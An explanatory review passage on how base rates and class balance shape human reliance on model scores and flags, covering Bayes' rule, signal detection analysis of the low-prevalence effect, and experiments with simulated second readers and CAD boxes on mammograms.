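# How class balance and base rates affect human reliance on model scores in decision-support experiments

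## What do class balance and base rate mean when a person works with a model's score?

In decision-support experiments, people judge cases with the help of a statistical model. A case may be a mammogram, a defendant or a card payment, and the question about it usually has two answers, such as cancer or no cancer. Researchers call the cases that have the condition positive and the others negative. The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of cases in a population that are truly positive. Class balance is the ratio of positives to negatives in a particular set of cases, such as the model's training data or the cases shown to participants. In cancer screening the base rate is often below one in a hundred, but in many experiments half the cases are positive.

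### A typical trial

Tsuchiya and Baba (2026), in *More Isn't Always Better*, ran a common kind of experiment. Participants read a short profile of a person, with details such as age, education, occupation and weekly working hours. They predicted whether that person earned more than 50,000 dollars a year and rated their confidence. They then saw a model's prediction with a brief explanation and gave a final answer, either keeping or changing their first one. The study also had tasks on reoffending and speed dating.

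Asking people for an answer before and after they see the advice lets researchers measure what the advice changed. Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 reliance studies in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, and 20 used this two-step order. Twenty of the 22 studies recruited lay people or crowd workers, so most of this evidence does not come from professionals doing their own job. Researchers can also show the case and the advice together. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates software that marks suspicious areas on scans, accepts either method, depending on how doctors will use the product. The FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) calls the two-step method sequential reading and the other concurrent reading.

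A model can output a risk score, which expresses how likely a case is to be positive, or a flag, a yes/no alert that appears when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more positive cases but also produces more false alarms. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of positive cases that the model flags, specificity is the share of negative cases that it leaves unflagged, and positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flags that are correct. As von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) point out in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, even physicians confuse sensitivity with PPV.

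A score can also be calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a model is calibrated, about 30 of every 100 cases with a score of 30% turn out positive. A model can separate positives from negatives very well and still give probabilities that are too high or too low throughout.

Reliance is the extent to which a person's decision follows the model's advice. It can be observed only when the person and the model disagree, because a participant who answered "no" before seeing the model's "no" would probably have kept that answer anyway. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines the level of reliance as the probability that the final answer is the model's, given that the person's own answer was different. Overreliance usually means following wrong advice, and underreliance means rejecting right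 advice. Ten of the 22 studies in the review by Raees and Papangelis use a finer pair of ratios. The first is how often people switched to the model's answer when they began wrong and the model was right. The second is how often they kept their own answer when they began right and the model was wrong.

### The same flag at three base rates

Take a model with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. Von Felten and colleagues use these figures to describe mammography at a base rate of 1%, and Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, use them to show what happens when a classifier moves from a balanced test set to a clinic where 10% of cases are positive. Per 1,000 cases the counts are these:

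| Base rate | Positives flagged | Positives missed | Negatives flagged | Negatives left unflagged | PPV | Unflagged cases that are positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 400 | 100 | 50 | 450 | 89% | 18% |
| 10% | 80 | 20 | 90 | 810 | 47% | 2.4% |
| 1% | 8 | 2 | 99 | 891 | 7.5% | 0.2% |

Every row uses the same model. When the base rate falls from 50% to 1%, the number of positives drops from 500 to 10, and the number of negatives, which are the cases that can produce false alarms, nearly doubles. A person using the model therefore goes from seeing eight correct flags in every nine to seeing about twelve false flags for every true one.

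Negative results, by contrast, become more reliable as the base rate falls. When half the cases are positive, nearly one unflagged case in five is positive. When 1% are positive, the figure is about one in 450. But 99% of cases were already negative before anyone ran the model, so the missing flag lowers the probability only from 1% to about 0.2%.

The total number of errors changes little in comparison. It falls from 150 per 1,000 in the balanced set to 110 and then to 101 at a 1% base rate, so overall accuracy rises while PPV drops sharply. The errors also shift from mostly misses (two thirds in the balanced set) to almost entirely false alarms (99 of 101 at 1%).

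Field data show the same pattern for a model with much higher specificity. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Mobile AI-Assisted Oral Lesion Triage for Community Oral Cancer Screening*, followed a system that graded lesions in photographs of the mouth during routine screening in Taiwan. Its specificity for high-risk lesions was 98.6% and its sensitivity was 75%. Of its 68 red flags, 12 were correct, a PPV of 17.6%. The true PPV may be even lower, because the specialists who set the reference labels had seen the model's output.

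### Bayes' rule in odds form

The arithmetic behind the table is easiest to follow in odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a base rate of 1% is odds of 1 to 99. Bayes' rule then reads:

odds after the result = odds before the result × likelihood ratio

For a flag, the likelihood ratio is the sensitivity divided by the false-alarm rate (one minus the specificity), which here is 0.8 / 0.1 = 8. A flag multiplies the odds by eight wherever the model is used, if its sensitivity and specificity stay the same. Odds of 1 to 1 become 8 to 1, a probability of 89%. Odds of 1 to 9 become 8 to 9, or 47%, and odds of 1 to 99 become 8 to 99, or 7.5%. For an unflagged case, the ratio is 0.2 / 0.9, about 0.22, so the odds fall to a little under a quarter of what they were.

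This form separates the strength of the model's evidence from the rarity of what the model is meant to detect, whereas PPV mixes the two. Haverkamp, Hindricks and Strodthoff (2026), in *KI-gestützte EKG-Diagnostik*, recommend it to cardiologists for that reason. Their example is a model that predicts atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, from a normal-looking electrocardiogram. Its likelihood ratio for a positive result is 3.85. In the study population, where 8.4% of patients had the disorder, the PPV was 26%. Among 50-year-olds in general, with a base rate of about 0.5%, the PPV would be 1.9%, with four true positives and 204 false positives per 1,000 people.

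Base-rate neglect means giving the starting odds too little weight. A person who reads a flag from the 80%/90% model as "80% likely to be positive" has ignored those odds altogether. A risk score already has some base rate built into it, usually that of the data used to build the model, so it needs correcting where the base rate is different.

### When to act on a flag

Whether to act on a case depends on both the probability that it is positive and how bad each of the two errors is. If a case is positive with probability p, acting on it has an expected harm of (1 − p) times the harm of a false alarm, and leaving it alone has an expected harm of p times the harm of a miss. Acting is better when the odds p / (1 − p) exceed the harm of a false alarm divided by the harm of a miss.

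*Extensions to decision curve analysis, a novel method for evaluating diagnostic tests* illustrates the rule with a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. A 20% risk is odds of 1 to 4, so he regards a missed cancer as four times as harmful as a needless biopsy. Conversely, a harm ratio of four gives a threshold of 1 / (4 + 1), or 20%.

Given the probabilities in the table, he should accept a biopsy after a flag in the balanced set (89%) and decline one without a flag (18%, just below his threshold). The same holds at a base rate of 10%. At 1%, a flagged case has a probability of only 7.5%, well below his threshold, so he should decline a biopsy, though the flag might justify a smaller step such as a second scan. Someone who thinks a miss is twenty times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy has a threshold just below 5%. That person should accept a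 biopsy after a flag even at a base rate of 1%, and in the balanced set should accept one with or without a flag. Godau and colleagues add that, for models that output scores, the rule gives the best decisions only if the scores are calibrated.

With a 20% threshold and a base rate of 1%, a person who disregards all 107 flags is following the best available policy, but the usual case-by-case definition would count eight instances of underreliance, one for each correct flag. Guo and colleagues object to this definition for a related reason. They compare a person's level of reliance with that of a rational decision-maker who has the same information and maximises the expected payoff, and they speak of overreliance only when the person's level is higher. Their benchmark already accounts for the base rate and the costs, but it requires much more work from researchers, who must specify a payoff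 and estimate what an ideal reader of the evidence would have done, and most studies still count case by case.

### Four shares that are easy to confuse

In a study, "imbalanced data" can refer to the class balance of the training data, the class balance of the cases that participants see, or the base rate in the population where the model will be used. The share of cases that the model gets wrong is separate from all three.

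In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, these differed. Forty-six lay participants decided whether fictitious patients had a cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two models in turn. One model was trained on equal numbers of each disease, and the other on a set in which about 90% of cases were dengue. On a common test set, the balanced model was right 82% of the time and the skewed model 73%. But the researchers showed participants 30 correct and 30 incorrect predictions from each, so both models' advice was wrong half the time. The instructions described dengue as "very rare", with six locally acquired cases in Europe, so participants who believed them would have expected to see almost none. Yet the case set for the balanced model had the three diseases in equal proportions, and the set for the skewed model contained extra dengue.

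Tsuchiya and Baba made the choices separately and more conservatively. They kept the original dataset's class balance in the 50 cases for each task and selected models that were right on exactly 35 of them. This fixed accuracy at 70% but not the split of the 15 errors between misses and false alarms, which matters to someone deciding whether to trust a flag.

Class balance can differ between stages even when no human reader is involved. In *Development and evaluation of CADe systems in low-prevalence setting*, Jaspers, Caetano and colleagues (2026) describe a competition between models to detect early cancer in Barrett's oesophagus, a condition of the gullet that doctors monitor with regular endoscopy. Positives made up 158 of the 3,095 training images (5%) and 3,232 of about 26,400 test images (12%). The organisers expected one positive per 100 negatives in practice, so they repeatedly resampled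 the test positives to reach that ratio. At that ratio, PPV was low for most of the eleven entries, including some that separated positives from negatives well.

### Why researchers balance their cases

The main reason is that an estimate of sensitivity depends only on the positive cases. At a base rate of 1%, 500 cases would include about five positives, and a single miss would lower the estimate by 20 percentage points. Liu and colleagues had this problem in the field. Half a year of screening yielded more than 4,000 usable images but only 16 high-risk lesions, and the 95% confidence interval for sensitivity ran from 50.5% to 89.8%.

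The other constraint is readers' time. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a meta-analysis, puts the typical base rate in European programmes at 0.5%. *Impact of AI on Breast Cancer Detection Rates in Mammography by Radiologists*, a study in Singapore, had 17 radiologists each read a test set containing 250 cancers. At the European rate, each radiologist would have had to read about 50,000 examinations to see that many. The study needed only 500 because it used an enriched test set, meaning one with a larger share of positives than real use has. The FDA permits enrichment for this reason. Some studies of reliance also oversample model errors, because researchers can't measure how people respond to wrong advice without showing them a fair amount of it.

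Enriching a study with positive cases makes it harder to infer how readers would perform in practice. Bayes' rule can convert a reader's sensitivity and specificity in the laboratory into the PPV at any other base rate, but only by assuming that both stay the same where positives are rare. That assumption is fair for software with a fixed threshold and a similar mix of easy and hard cases. For a person it is a guess, because people may change their criterion (the amount of evidence they demand before calling a case positive) and may treat a flag differently after a long run of false ones. The FDA warns that enrichment will probably alter readers' performance compared with clinical practice.

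*Artificial intelligence–assisted breast ultrasound* used 129 malignant and 129 benign lesions and told readers that the two were about equally common. This helps prevent mistaken expectations about the study cases, but readers would not expect that balance in a screening clinic. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* acknowledges that enrichment may have made readers more vigilant, and recommends treating its findings on behaviour as relative effects because every arm had the same enrichment. That reasoning supports the conclusion that the arms really differed on those cases. The difference might not be as large in routine screening, because the rarity of cancer could change how readers respond to the model itself and so shift the arms by different amounts.

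## Do people judge cases differently when positives are rare?

People working without a model usually become less willing to call a case positive when positives are rare. They raise fewer false alarms but miss a larger share of the positives. Psychologists call this rise in misses the low-prevalence effect. Sensitivity measured in an experiment where half the cases are positive may therefore overstate what the same people achieve in a clinic or at an airport, where positives are rare. But anyone who wants to make few errors should demand more evidence for something rare, so a higher miss rate does not by itself prove that people are judging badly.

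### Separating discrimination from the criterion

Signal detection theory treats a yes/no judgement as a measurement compared with a cut-off. A radiologist judges how suspicious a mammogram looks and calls it positive if it looks suspicious enough to pass the cut-off. Positives look more suspicious than negatives on average, but the two overlap, so every cut-off produces some errors.

In the standard version of the theory, the impressions follow two bell curves of equal width, one for negatives and one for positives. The distance between their peaks, in standard deviations, is d', the measure of discrimination. The criterion c is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between the peaks. At c = 0 the person misses positives as often as they raise false alarms on negatives. A higher c is more conservative (fewer cases called positive) and a lower one more liberal. If Φ(z) is the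 share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, then:

share of positives caught = Φ(d'/2 − c)

share of negatives called positive = Φ(−d'/2 − c)

The best criterion follows from Bayes' rule in odds form. An impression of strength x, measured from the midpoint, is e^(d'x) times as likely to come from a positive as from a negative. Someone who wants as few errors as possible should answer "positive" whenever the resulting odds, e^(d'x) × p/(1 − p), exceed 1, which happens when x is above

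c = ln((1 − p)/p) / d'

For an observer with a d' of 2.2, the formula gives these results:

| Base rate | Best c | Positives caught | Negatives called positive | Errors per 1,000 cases | Errors per 1,000 if c stays at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 86% | 14% | 136 | 136 |
| 10% | 1.0 | 54% | 2% | 62 | 136 |
| 1% | 2.1 | 16% | 0.07% | 9 | 136 |

At a base rate of 10%, the best observer misses 46% of the positives, over three times the share missed in the balanced set, but makes fewer than half as many errors overall as someone who keeps the old criterion. The observer's eyesight and skill are the same in every row. AUC also stays at about 0.94, because it measures how well a person ranks cases and doesn't depend on where they set the criterion.

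The bottom row also shows why accuracy is a poor goal for screening. An observer who called every image negative without looking would make 10 errors per 1,000, only one more than the best observer. If a miss does k times as much harm as a false alarm, the formula becomes c = (ln((1 − p)/p) − ln k) / d'. With k = 20 and a base rate of 1%, the best criterion is about 0.7, and the observer catches 65% of positives with 3.4% false alarms. With k = 99, the best criterion returns to zero. Whether a rise in misses is sensible therefore depends on how harmful misses are relative to false alarms, which most experiments on the low-prevalence effect did not specify.

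### Misses in visual search

Most of the evidence comes from visual search, in which a person looks for a target among other objects. In the founding experiment, published by Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner in 2005, participants searched cluttered displays loosely modelled on airport X-rays. They missed 7% of targets when half the displays contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, list later demonstrations of this effect with letters, driving hazards, baggage scans, mammograms and skin lesions.

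Vigilance research had already shown that people overlook rare signals. In those tasks the signal was brief, so a moment's inattention was enough to miss it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that a screening image, by contrast, stays in view until the expert decides to move on. The search experiments showed that people miss rare targets even when they can look for as long as they like.

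Wolfe and colleagues followed up with simulated baggage screening, with weapons in either 50% or 2% of bags. WBUR (2011) reported Wolfe's illustration of the result. If 20 bags containing guns or knives are in a pile of 40, a typical participant misses about four of them, compared with eight or nine if the same 20 are in a pile of 1,000.

People can also miss a particular type of target more often when that type is rare. In *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect*, Mitroff and Biggs analysed millions of searches from a smartphone game about airport screening. Of the 78 forbidden items, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15% of bags. Players found these 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared in more than 1% of bags, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Players had less chance to learn what the rarest items looked like,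 so they may have missed them partly because they didn't recognise them and partly because they didn't expect them. Mammography has the same problem, since some signs of cancer are far rarer than cancer itself.

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications, each between a condition with 1–30% targets and one with 40–60%. People were less willing to report a target when targets were rare. Their criterion was more conservative by 1.8 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.1), which is a very large effect for a psychology study. Their ability to tell targets from non-targets (d') differed by 0.13 standard deviations, with a confidence interval that included zero. Professionals did not differ reliably from novices.

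The figure of 1.8 is probably too high. Smaller studies reported larger shifts, which can happen when researchers publish only striking results. Caruso and colleagues also could obtain usable data for fewer than half of about 140 eligible comparisons. They doubt that selective publication explains the pattern, and it would have to be extreme to produce an effect this large if there were no real effect. A more practical limitation is that most of the low-prevalence conditions had 2–5% targets, and few had less than 1%, as in cancer screening.

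### Why people miss rare targets

A stable d' with a rising c suggests that people demand more evidence, but doesn't prove it, because anything else that makes a person answer "absent" more often also raises misses and lowers false alarms.

One such cause is that people may stop searching before they reach the target, after seeing hundreds of displays without one. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that prevalence changed both the criterion and the time people took to answer "absent", while d' stayed the same. They proposed that people have two thresholds, one for deciding whether an item is a target and another for deciding when to quit. Quitting early cannot be the whole explanation, because miss rates remained fairly high in an earlier experiment in which Wolfe and colleagues penalised people for answering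 too fast.

Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, suspected another explanation, that people often press the "absent" key out of habit and see the rare target just afterward. Twenty young adults looked for a tool among other everyday objects, with a tool present in 50%, 10% or 2% of displays. Ten of them could press a key to reverse their previous answer. The ten without this key missed 10%, 19% and 31% of the tools as prevalence fell. The ten with it missed 4%, 10% and 10% after corrections, and almost all their corrections reversed misses. Before corrections, their miss rates were similar to the other group's.

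Signal detection measures alone do little to distinguish a criterion shift from slips in responding. In the group without the key, the average miss and false-alarm rates give a d' of about 3.7 at all three prevalence levels, while c rises from 0.6 to 1.4. This pattern fits a criterion shift, but the other group's corrections suggest that many of the misses were slips.

Slips matter less outside fast, repetitive tasks like this one. Fleck and Mitroff's participants typically answered within three seconds over 1,400 displays, whereas radiologists, as they note, spend 30 to 90 seconds on an X-ray. Baggage screeners work at a pace closer to the participants', taking three to five seconds a bag. The experiment was also small, with ten people in the group. Misses rose from 4% to 10%, and although the rise was not statistically significant, that does not establish that prevalence had no effect.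 Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe reported in 2009 that people often missed some kinds of rare target even when they could correct their answers.

The newest proposal is that people miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in either 10% or 50% of displays. A quarter of the trials were followed by a prompt asking whether the participant had been thinking about the task. People missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the statistical comparisons, adding prevalence to a model that already included mind wandering improved it little or not at all.

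Dewis and colleagues do not conclude that mind wandering explains everything, with good reason. In one key comparison, the best-fitting model included no effect of prevalence at all, even on mind wandering, although participants missed more targets at low prevalence. With 27 people in one group and 33 in the other, the data may be too noisy to distinguish the models. Participants' reports of mind wandering could also be partly a result of their errors. The researchers withheld feedback so that participants would not learn of a miss and then blame it on a lapse of attention. But Fleck and Mitroff had found that people slowed down after a miss even without feedback, which suggests that they sometimes knew they had missed a target.

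These explanations can all contribute to misses, and how much each contributes affects which remedies will help most. A correction key helps with slips, and breaks might help with wandering attention. If people have raised their criterion, they need a reason to lower it. Researchers have lowered it by inserting short runs of frequent targets with feedback, and by giving false feedback that exaggerates the number of misses. *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions* (Lyu, Levari and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment by Schwark and colleagues in which false feedback helped people find more targets but also led to more false alarms, as expected with a lower criterion.

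### Hidden test cases in a mammography practice

Students searching for tools have little at stake, but Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested radiologists at work. They took 100 mammograms, half with cancer and half without, gave them fictitious names and histories, and added them to the normal screening workload of a Boston hospital over nine months. This raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to about 1%. Fourteen radiologists had agreed to take part, but none reported recognising a test case. Each case went to one radiologist, and the software revealed that it was a test only if the radiologist tried to file an abnormal report.

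Nine months after that phase ended, six of the fourteen read all 100 cases in a laboratory session of about three hours, in which half the cases were cancers. The results were:

| | In the clinic (about 1% cancers) | In the laboratory (50% cancers) |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers missed | 30% | 12% |
| Normal cases called abnormal | 20% | 27% |

The difference in misses was statistically significant, but the difference in false positives was not. The pattern held when Evans and colleagues restricted the clinic data to the six radiologists who did both parts, and also when they removed cases that a radiologist had seen twice.

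Neither miss rate measures the hospital's ordinary performance, because some of the 50 cancers came from mammograms that a radiologist had originally read as negative and on which the tumour was visible only in hindsight. Wolfe made the same point in *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers* in Scientific American, and suggested that rarity might account for about half of all cancers missed in screening. That estimate assumes that prevalence caused the whole difference in miss rates between the clinic and the laboratory.

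Prevalence may not have caused the difference between the clinic and laboratory results, because the sessions also differed in place, date, pace and stakes. A false alarm had no consequences in the laboratory, but in the clinic it would normally send a healthy woman for more tests. That alone could make radiologists more conservative in the clinic. Evans and colleagues reply that motivation should, if anything, have been higher with apparently real patients. They add that a cleaner experiment is impossible because radiologists would notice at once if half their screening patients had cancer, and a laboratory session at 1% prevalence would need thousands of normal mammograms.

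Converting the error rates into d' and c shows that the criterion (c) moved in the expected direction, from −0.3 in the laboratory to +0.2 in the clinic, but discrimination (d') also seems to have dropped, from about 1.8 to 1.4. If only the criterion had changed, the observed fall in false positives would have come with a rise in misses from 12% to about 17%, but they rose to 30%. The extra misses could be due to early quitting or distraction in the clinic, or to chance. With 50 cancers read once each, the true miss rate in the clinic could plausibly lie anywhere between 19% and 44%.

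The shift was also small compared with the optimal one. An ideal observer with a d' of 1.8 who weighed misses against false alarms the same way in both settings would have raised c by about 2.6 when the share of cancers fell from 50% to 1%. The radiologists raised it by about 0.4. They may have given misses much more weight when they thought the patients were real, or they may have adjusted too little. Either way, they don't seem to have overreacted to the rarity of cancer. Evans and colleagues say that caution about reporting rare events is usually adaptive, but worry that it does harm in screening because a missed cancer is so serious.

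### Stable AUC, moving criterion

In a 2003 laboratory study, David Gur and colleagues varied the prevalence of disease in the images that readers interpreted and found no significant effect on AUC. Fleck and Mitroff cited this as evidence that prevalence does not explain radiologists' errors.

AUC, however, is unaffected by the kind of change that the search experiments found. Researchers usually calculate it from confidence ratings, and it depends only on the order of those ratings. If a reader becomes less confident about every image by the same amount, the AUC stays the same, but borderline cancers drop below the level at which the reader would recall the patient. Gur and colleagues reanalysed their data in 2008 and found that confidence ratings had changed with prevalence. Evans and colleagues note that the pattern fits a criterion shift. The two groups therefore disagree less than their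 main findings suggest. Gur's readers could rank images equally well at each prevalence level, but that is little evidence of how many cancers they would have missed at a fixed cut-off.

Another study from Gur's group, also from 2008, is harder to reconcile with the Boston result. It described a "laboratory effect" in which radiologists performed better when they read screening mammograms in the clinic than when they reread the same mammograms in a laboratory. A similar comparison in Boston found the opposite. The two studies used different cases, and the Boston set deliberately included cancers that someone had already overlooked. Still, the conflict is a reason not to assume that laboratory readings are just more attentive clinical readings, or that prevalence explains every difference between the two.

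### When people widen the category instead

Rarity can also make people more willing to call a case positive. Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed people coloured dots, one at a time, on a scale from purple to blue. As the share of dots from the blue half fell gradually from 50% to 6%, people began to call purplish dots blue. Other participants began to see neutral faces as threatening when threatening faces became rare, and innocuous requests as unethical when unethical requests became rare. The effect persisted when people were warned about it and when they were paid to resist it.

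Lyu and colleagues, including both Levari and Wolfe, suspected that feedback explained the contradiction, since Levari's participants had received none. They repeated the dot task online with 60 people, who each did it with and without feedback after every answer. After 200 trials, the share of blue dots dropped from 50% to 10% without warning. People then became less willing to call a dot blue when they received feedback and more willing when they didn't, while their ability to tell the colors apart (d') hardly changed.

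Their explanation is that people try to keep their behaviour steady and use whatever information they have. People without feedback notice that they are saying "blue" less often, suspect they have become too strict, and start calling doubtful dots blue. People with feedback learn that most of their mistakes are now false alarms, because most dots are not blue, and become stricter.

Later work supports the role of feedback but suggests that the widening effect is less general. Caruso and colleagues found larger conservative shifts in search studies that gave feedback after each trial than in those without it. They also summarise a study by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, in which novices and experts looked for cancerous blood cells. Both groups became more conservative when cancerous cells were rare and feedback was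 available, but neither group's criterion moved significantly without feedback. In Wolfe's large online study of skin lesions, *How one block of trials influences the next* (2022), people without feedback did widen the category slightly.

Fleck and Mitroff found the low-prevalence effect even without giving feedback, but they told participants how common the targets would be. The important factor seems to be whether people know that positives are rare. If they learn this from feedback, instructions or experience, they should become more conservative about calling a case positive. People are most likely to widen the category when its boundary is vague, they judge items one at a time, and nobody tells them how common positives are or whether their answers were right.

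Screening radiologists belong with the first group because they know that cancer is rare, even though they seldom learn right away whether a reading was correct. Caruso and colleagues warn that experiments with constant feedback may exaggerate the effect for people in that position. A reviewer who screens messages for vaguely defined misconduct, and rarely learns how a case ended, could shift in the opposite direction.

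People can also keep using a criterion after conditions change. When Lyu and colleagues repeated their experiment with rounded and bumpy shapes, people who had the feedback session first stayed conservative in the session without feedback, and the widening effect disappeared. Practice trials can therefore affect an experiment's main result. If participants train on a balanced set with feedback and then judge cases with rare positives and no feedback, they may keep the criterion they formed in training, and researchers would underestimate how many positives people miss after months on the job.

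## Does a model's advice help less when positives are rare?

In several laboratory experiments, a model's advice helped less when positives were rare. Advice that improves decisions when half the cases are positive can be useless or harmful when only one in ten is, mainly because more of the model's alerts are then false. There is much less evidence for this than for the low-prevalence effect itself. Few researchers have varied the base rate while people had a model's advice, and most of those who did used lay observers and simulated models. One of the clearest results is public only as two sentences in a trial registration. The answer also depends on which errors matter, because advice about rare positives can reduce misses while increasing false alarms.

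### A simulated second reader

Wolfe's laboratory studies advice with the Human-AI Collaboration Tester, a task in which observers see an array of coloured shapes and judge from the predominant colour whether the "case" is bad. The number of shapes of each colour comes from one of two bell curves, so the task closely follows signal detection theory. Observers need no medical knowledge, and nobody can avoid all errors.

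In one version, the model acts as a second reader. The observer answers first, while the model classifies the same case in the background. If the two disagree, the observer finds out and can keep or change the answer. The model has a d' of 2.2 and a slightly conservative criterion of 0.5, so it catches 73% of positives and wrongly flags 5.5% of negatives.

Mass General Brigham's *Project 3 Example*, the registration of the seventh experiment in the series, summarises the results of the third and fourth. Observers did better with the second reader than alone when 50% of cases were bad, but significantly worse than alone when 10% were. The registration gives no figures for either difference and suggests that each experiment had only about 12 observers.

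The seventh experiment was meant to fill in the curve. Twelve observers would judge 200 cases at each of four base rates (10%, 33%, 67% and 90%), once with the second reader and once without, and would learn after each case whether they were right. The researchers predicted that the second reader would be less effective at low prevalence because its comments would have a low PPV. The registry lists the study as completed, but the laboratory does not seem to have published the results. Wolfe (2023) made the same point about AI in general in *Many Screens, One Human*, a talk on surveillance, saying that unless the AI is perfect, "alerts have a PPV problem".

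### How a helpful comment becomes a harmful one

The size of the PPV problem is easy to work out under some simplifying assumptions. Suppose that the observer is as good as the model (a d' of 2.2), uses the criterion that makes the fewest errors at each base rate, and errs independently of the model. Per 1,000 cases, the second reader's comments then turn out as follows:

| | 50% positives | 10% positives |
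|---|---|---|
| Errors by the observer alone | 136 | 62 |
| "You missed one": right / wrong | 49 / 24 | 33 / 48 |
| Share of these comments that are right | 68% | 41% |
| "That was a false alarm": right / wrong | 64 / 119 | 15 / 15 |
| Share of these comments that are right | 35% | 51% |

An observer who accepted every "you missed one" comment and ignored the others would make 110 errors instead of 136 in the balanced set, but 77 instead of 62 at a base rate of 10%. This matches the pattern in Wolfe's laboratory. The match doesn't prove that the observers behaved this way, since someone who accepted every comment of both kinds would make more errors than they would alone at both base rates.

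Overall, the second reader is right in 44% of disagreements in the balanced set and 43% at the lower base rate, so an observer who tracked only this overall rate would see almost no change. To use the advice well, the observer would have to judge the two kinds of comment separately and notice that one had become less trustworthy and the other more so.

The 41% would be lower if people did not adjust to rarity. When positives are rare, the observer demands more evidence before calling a case positive, and so misses more positives that the model can find. If the observer kept the neutral criterion from the balanced set, only 19% of the "you missed one" comments would be right at a base rate of 10%.

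Whether the advice is harmful at 10% also depends on how much worse it is to miss a positive than to raise a false alarm. Those comments would help the observer find 33 of the 46 positives they missed, but would add 48 false alarms, or about three for every two positives found. The observer would make more errors in total, but the advice would still be very useful in cancer screening, where missing a cancer is much worse than raising a false alarm.

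The least realistic assumption is that errors are independent, because people and models often misjudge the same images, but it matters little for the comparison. If the observer's and the model's impressions of cases of the same kind had a correlation of 0.5, the "you missed one" comments would be right about 65% of the time in the balanced set and 38% at a base rate of 10%. The comments would also be rarer, and at the 10% base rate the model would catch 26 missed positives instead of 33.

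People may not account for this overlap. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that professional radiologists treated their own information and an AI's predictions as statistically independent. They also gave the predictions too little weight, and on average did no better with the predictions than without them.

### Boxes on mammograms

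Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks suspicious areas on a scan. Kunar, Watson and colleagues at the University of Warwick tested how such marks affect people when cancers are rare (*Low Prevalence Search for Cancers in Mammograms*, 2017). They pasted images of real tumours into normal mammograms and trained lay participants, mostly in their early twenties, to find them. Each of the five experiments had 24 participants.

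In the first experiments, all participants looked for one particular cancer. A red box represented the software's mark. It surrounded the cancer in 60% of cancer images, was in the wrong place in 20%, and was absent from the other 20%. About a quarter of normal images had a box. These proportions were the same at both base rates, but 58% of boxes contained a cancer in the balanced set, compared with fewer than 5% when 2% of images had a cancer.

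The table gives the share of cancers that participants missed, after they had a chance to correct slips.

| | 50% of images with cancer | 2% of images with cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No model (a separate group) | 0.7% | 10.2% |
| Box around the cancer | 0.1% | 5.6% |
| Box in the wrong place | 2.5% | 14.8% |
| No box | 1.7% | 25.8% |

False alarms were rare throughout, at 3% or less. Participants missed more cancers when prevalence was low, even when a box surrounded the cancer, but the increase was by far the largest for cancers the simulated software had failed to mark. Kunar and colleagues attribute this to overreliance, meaning participants trusted the software to point out any cancer and searched less carefully when it marked nothing.

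At low prevalence, weighting the rows by how often each occurred gives an overall miss rate of 11.5% with the boxes and 10.2% in the group without them. The boxes redistributed the misses without reducing them. The comparison is rough because participants with the boxes saw 5,000 low-prevalence images over five sessions, while those without saw 1,000. Boredom may therefore account for some of the extra misses.

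Some of the apparent overreliance was also reasonable. At the lower base rate, an image with a box anywhere had a 6.4% chance of containing a cancer, compared with about 0.5% for an image without a box. Participants who hurried through unmarked images were focusing their effort where they were most likely to find a cancer. Even a misplaced box was a reason to look harder, which may be why participants missed fewer cancers when the box was in the wrong place than when there was no box.

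The later experiments used four different cancers and four benign masses, which is closer to a radiologist's task. In the low-prevalence condition, 4% of images had a mass, and half of those masses were cancers. False alarms are the share of mass-free images that participants called positive.

| | Cancers missed, 50% with a mass | Cancers missed, 4% with a mass | False alarms, 50% with a mass | False alarms, 4% with a mass |
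|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model (a separate group) | 8.5% | 20.0% | 10.8% | 13.1% |
| Box around the mass | 2.1% | 3.0% | – | – |
| Box in the wrong place | 24.8% | 24.4% | 45.6% | 47.0% |
| No box | 13.5% | 16.3% | 27.4% | 32.2% |

Here the group with boxes missed about as many cancers in the balanced set as when masses were rare, so the low-prevalence effect disappeared. Kunar and colleagues suspected that habits from the long low-prevalence sessions had carried over, so they reran the balanced version with new participants who did only that version. Misses stayed high for cancers outside a box or without one (18% and 15%), which is evidence against carry-over. But false alarms fell to 11% with a box and 7% without. That drop could be due to carry-over in the earlier group or to chance, since both groups were small.

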